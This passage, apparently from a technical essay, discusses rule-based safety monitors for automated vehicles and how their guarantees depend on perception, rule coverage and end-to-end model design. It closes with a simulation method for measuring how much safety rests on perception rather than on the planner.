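Koopman, Osyk and Weast replied to RSS that much of the difficulty lies in its proof's assumptions about friction, slopes and other vehicles' brakes. Westhofen and colleagues' tram example adds a semantic problem, because a correct distance rule does not help when the perception system fails to classify a vehicle as one. Salem and colleagues' point about operating conditions also applies to the rules, since an error-free monitor can still lack a rule that a new scene requires.

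Supporters of monitors have answers to some of this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different braking limits for rain and ice, and propose separate sensing channels so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues extended the Simplex idea to perception with a lidar algorithm whose detection limits they could derive. These answers also assume that the vehicle can recognise ice, that the sensing channels don't fail together, and that the obstacle is tall enough for the algorithm to detect.

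In step-by-step simulator tests of *AutoAgent0*, the rule-based check removed most of the collisions, and better perception removed nearly half of the rest.

As critics point out, a monitor moves the burden of proof to perception and the rules. This is still a large gain where the new claims are easier to test. In the motorway example, the required driving fell from 30 million hours to 15,000 under favourable assumptions. The case for leaving the learned planner largely unproved is therefore fairly strong, but it does not extend to learned perception, because the monitor itself depends on perception.

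For an end-to-end model, the gain from the monitor depends on whether it gets its object detections from a separate source. If it uses detections from the network it checks, retraining that network can change both the plan and the detections used to check it. Regulators have not decided how to treat end-to-end models. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN working group consider specific requirements for them, because their decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce.

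A developer can use two sets of simulations to measure how much safety now depends on perception rather than the planner. One set would combine a deliberately bad planner with accurate perception, and the other would combine a good planner with injected perception faults. If collisions stay close to zero in the first set and rise sharply in the second, further testing should concentrate on perception. Neither set would reveal a missing rule unless it included scenes that the developers had not used to write the rules.
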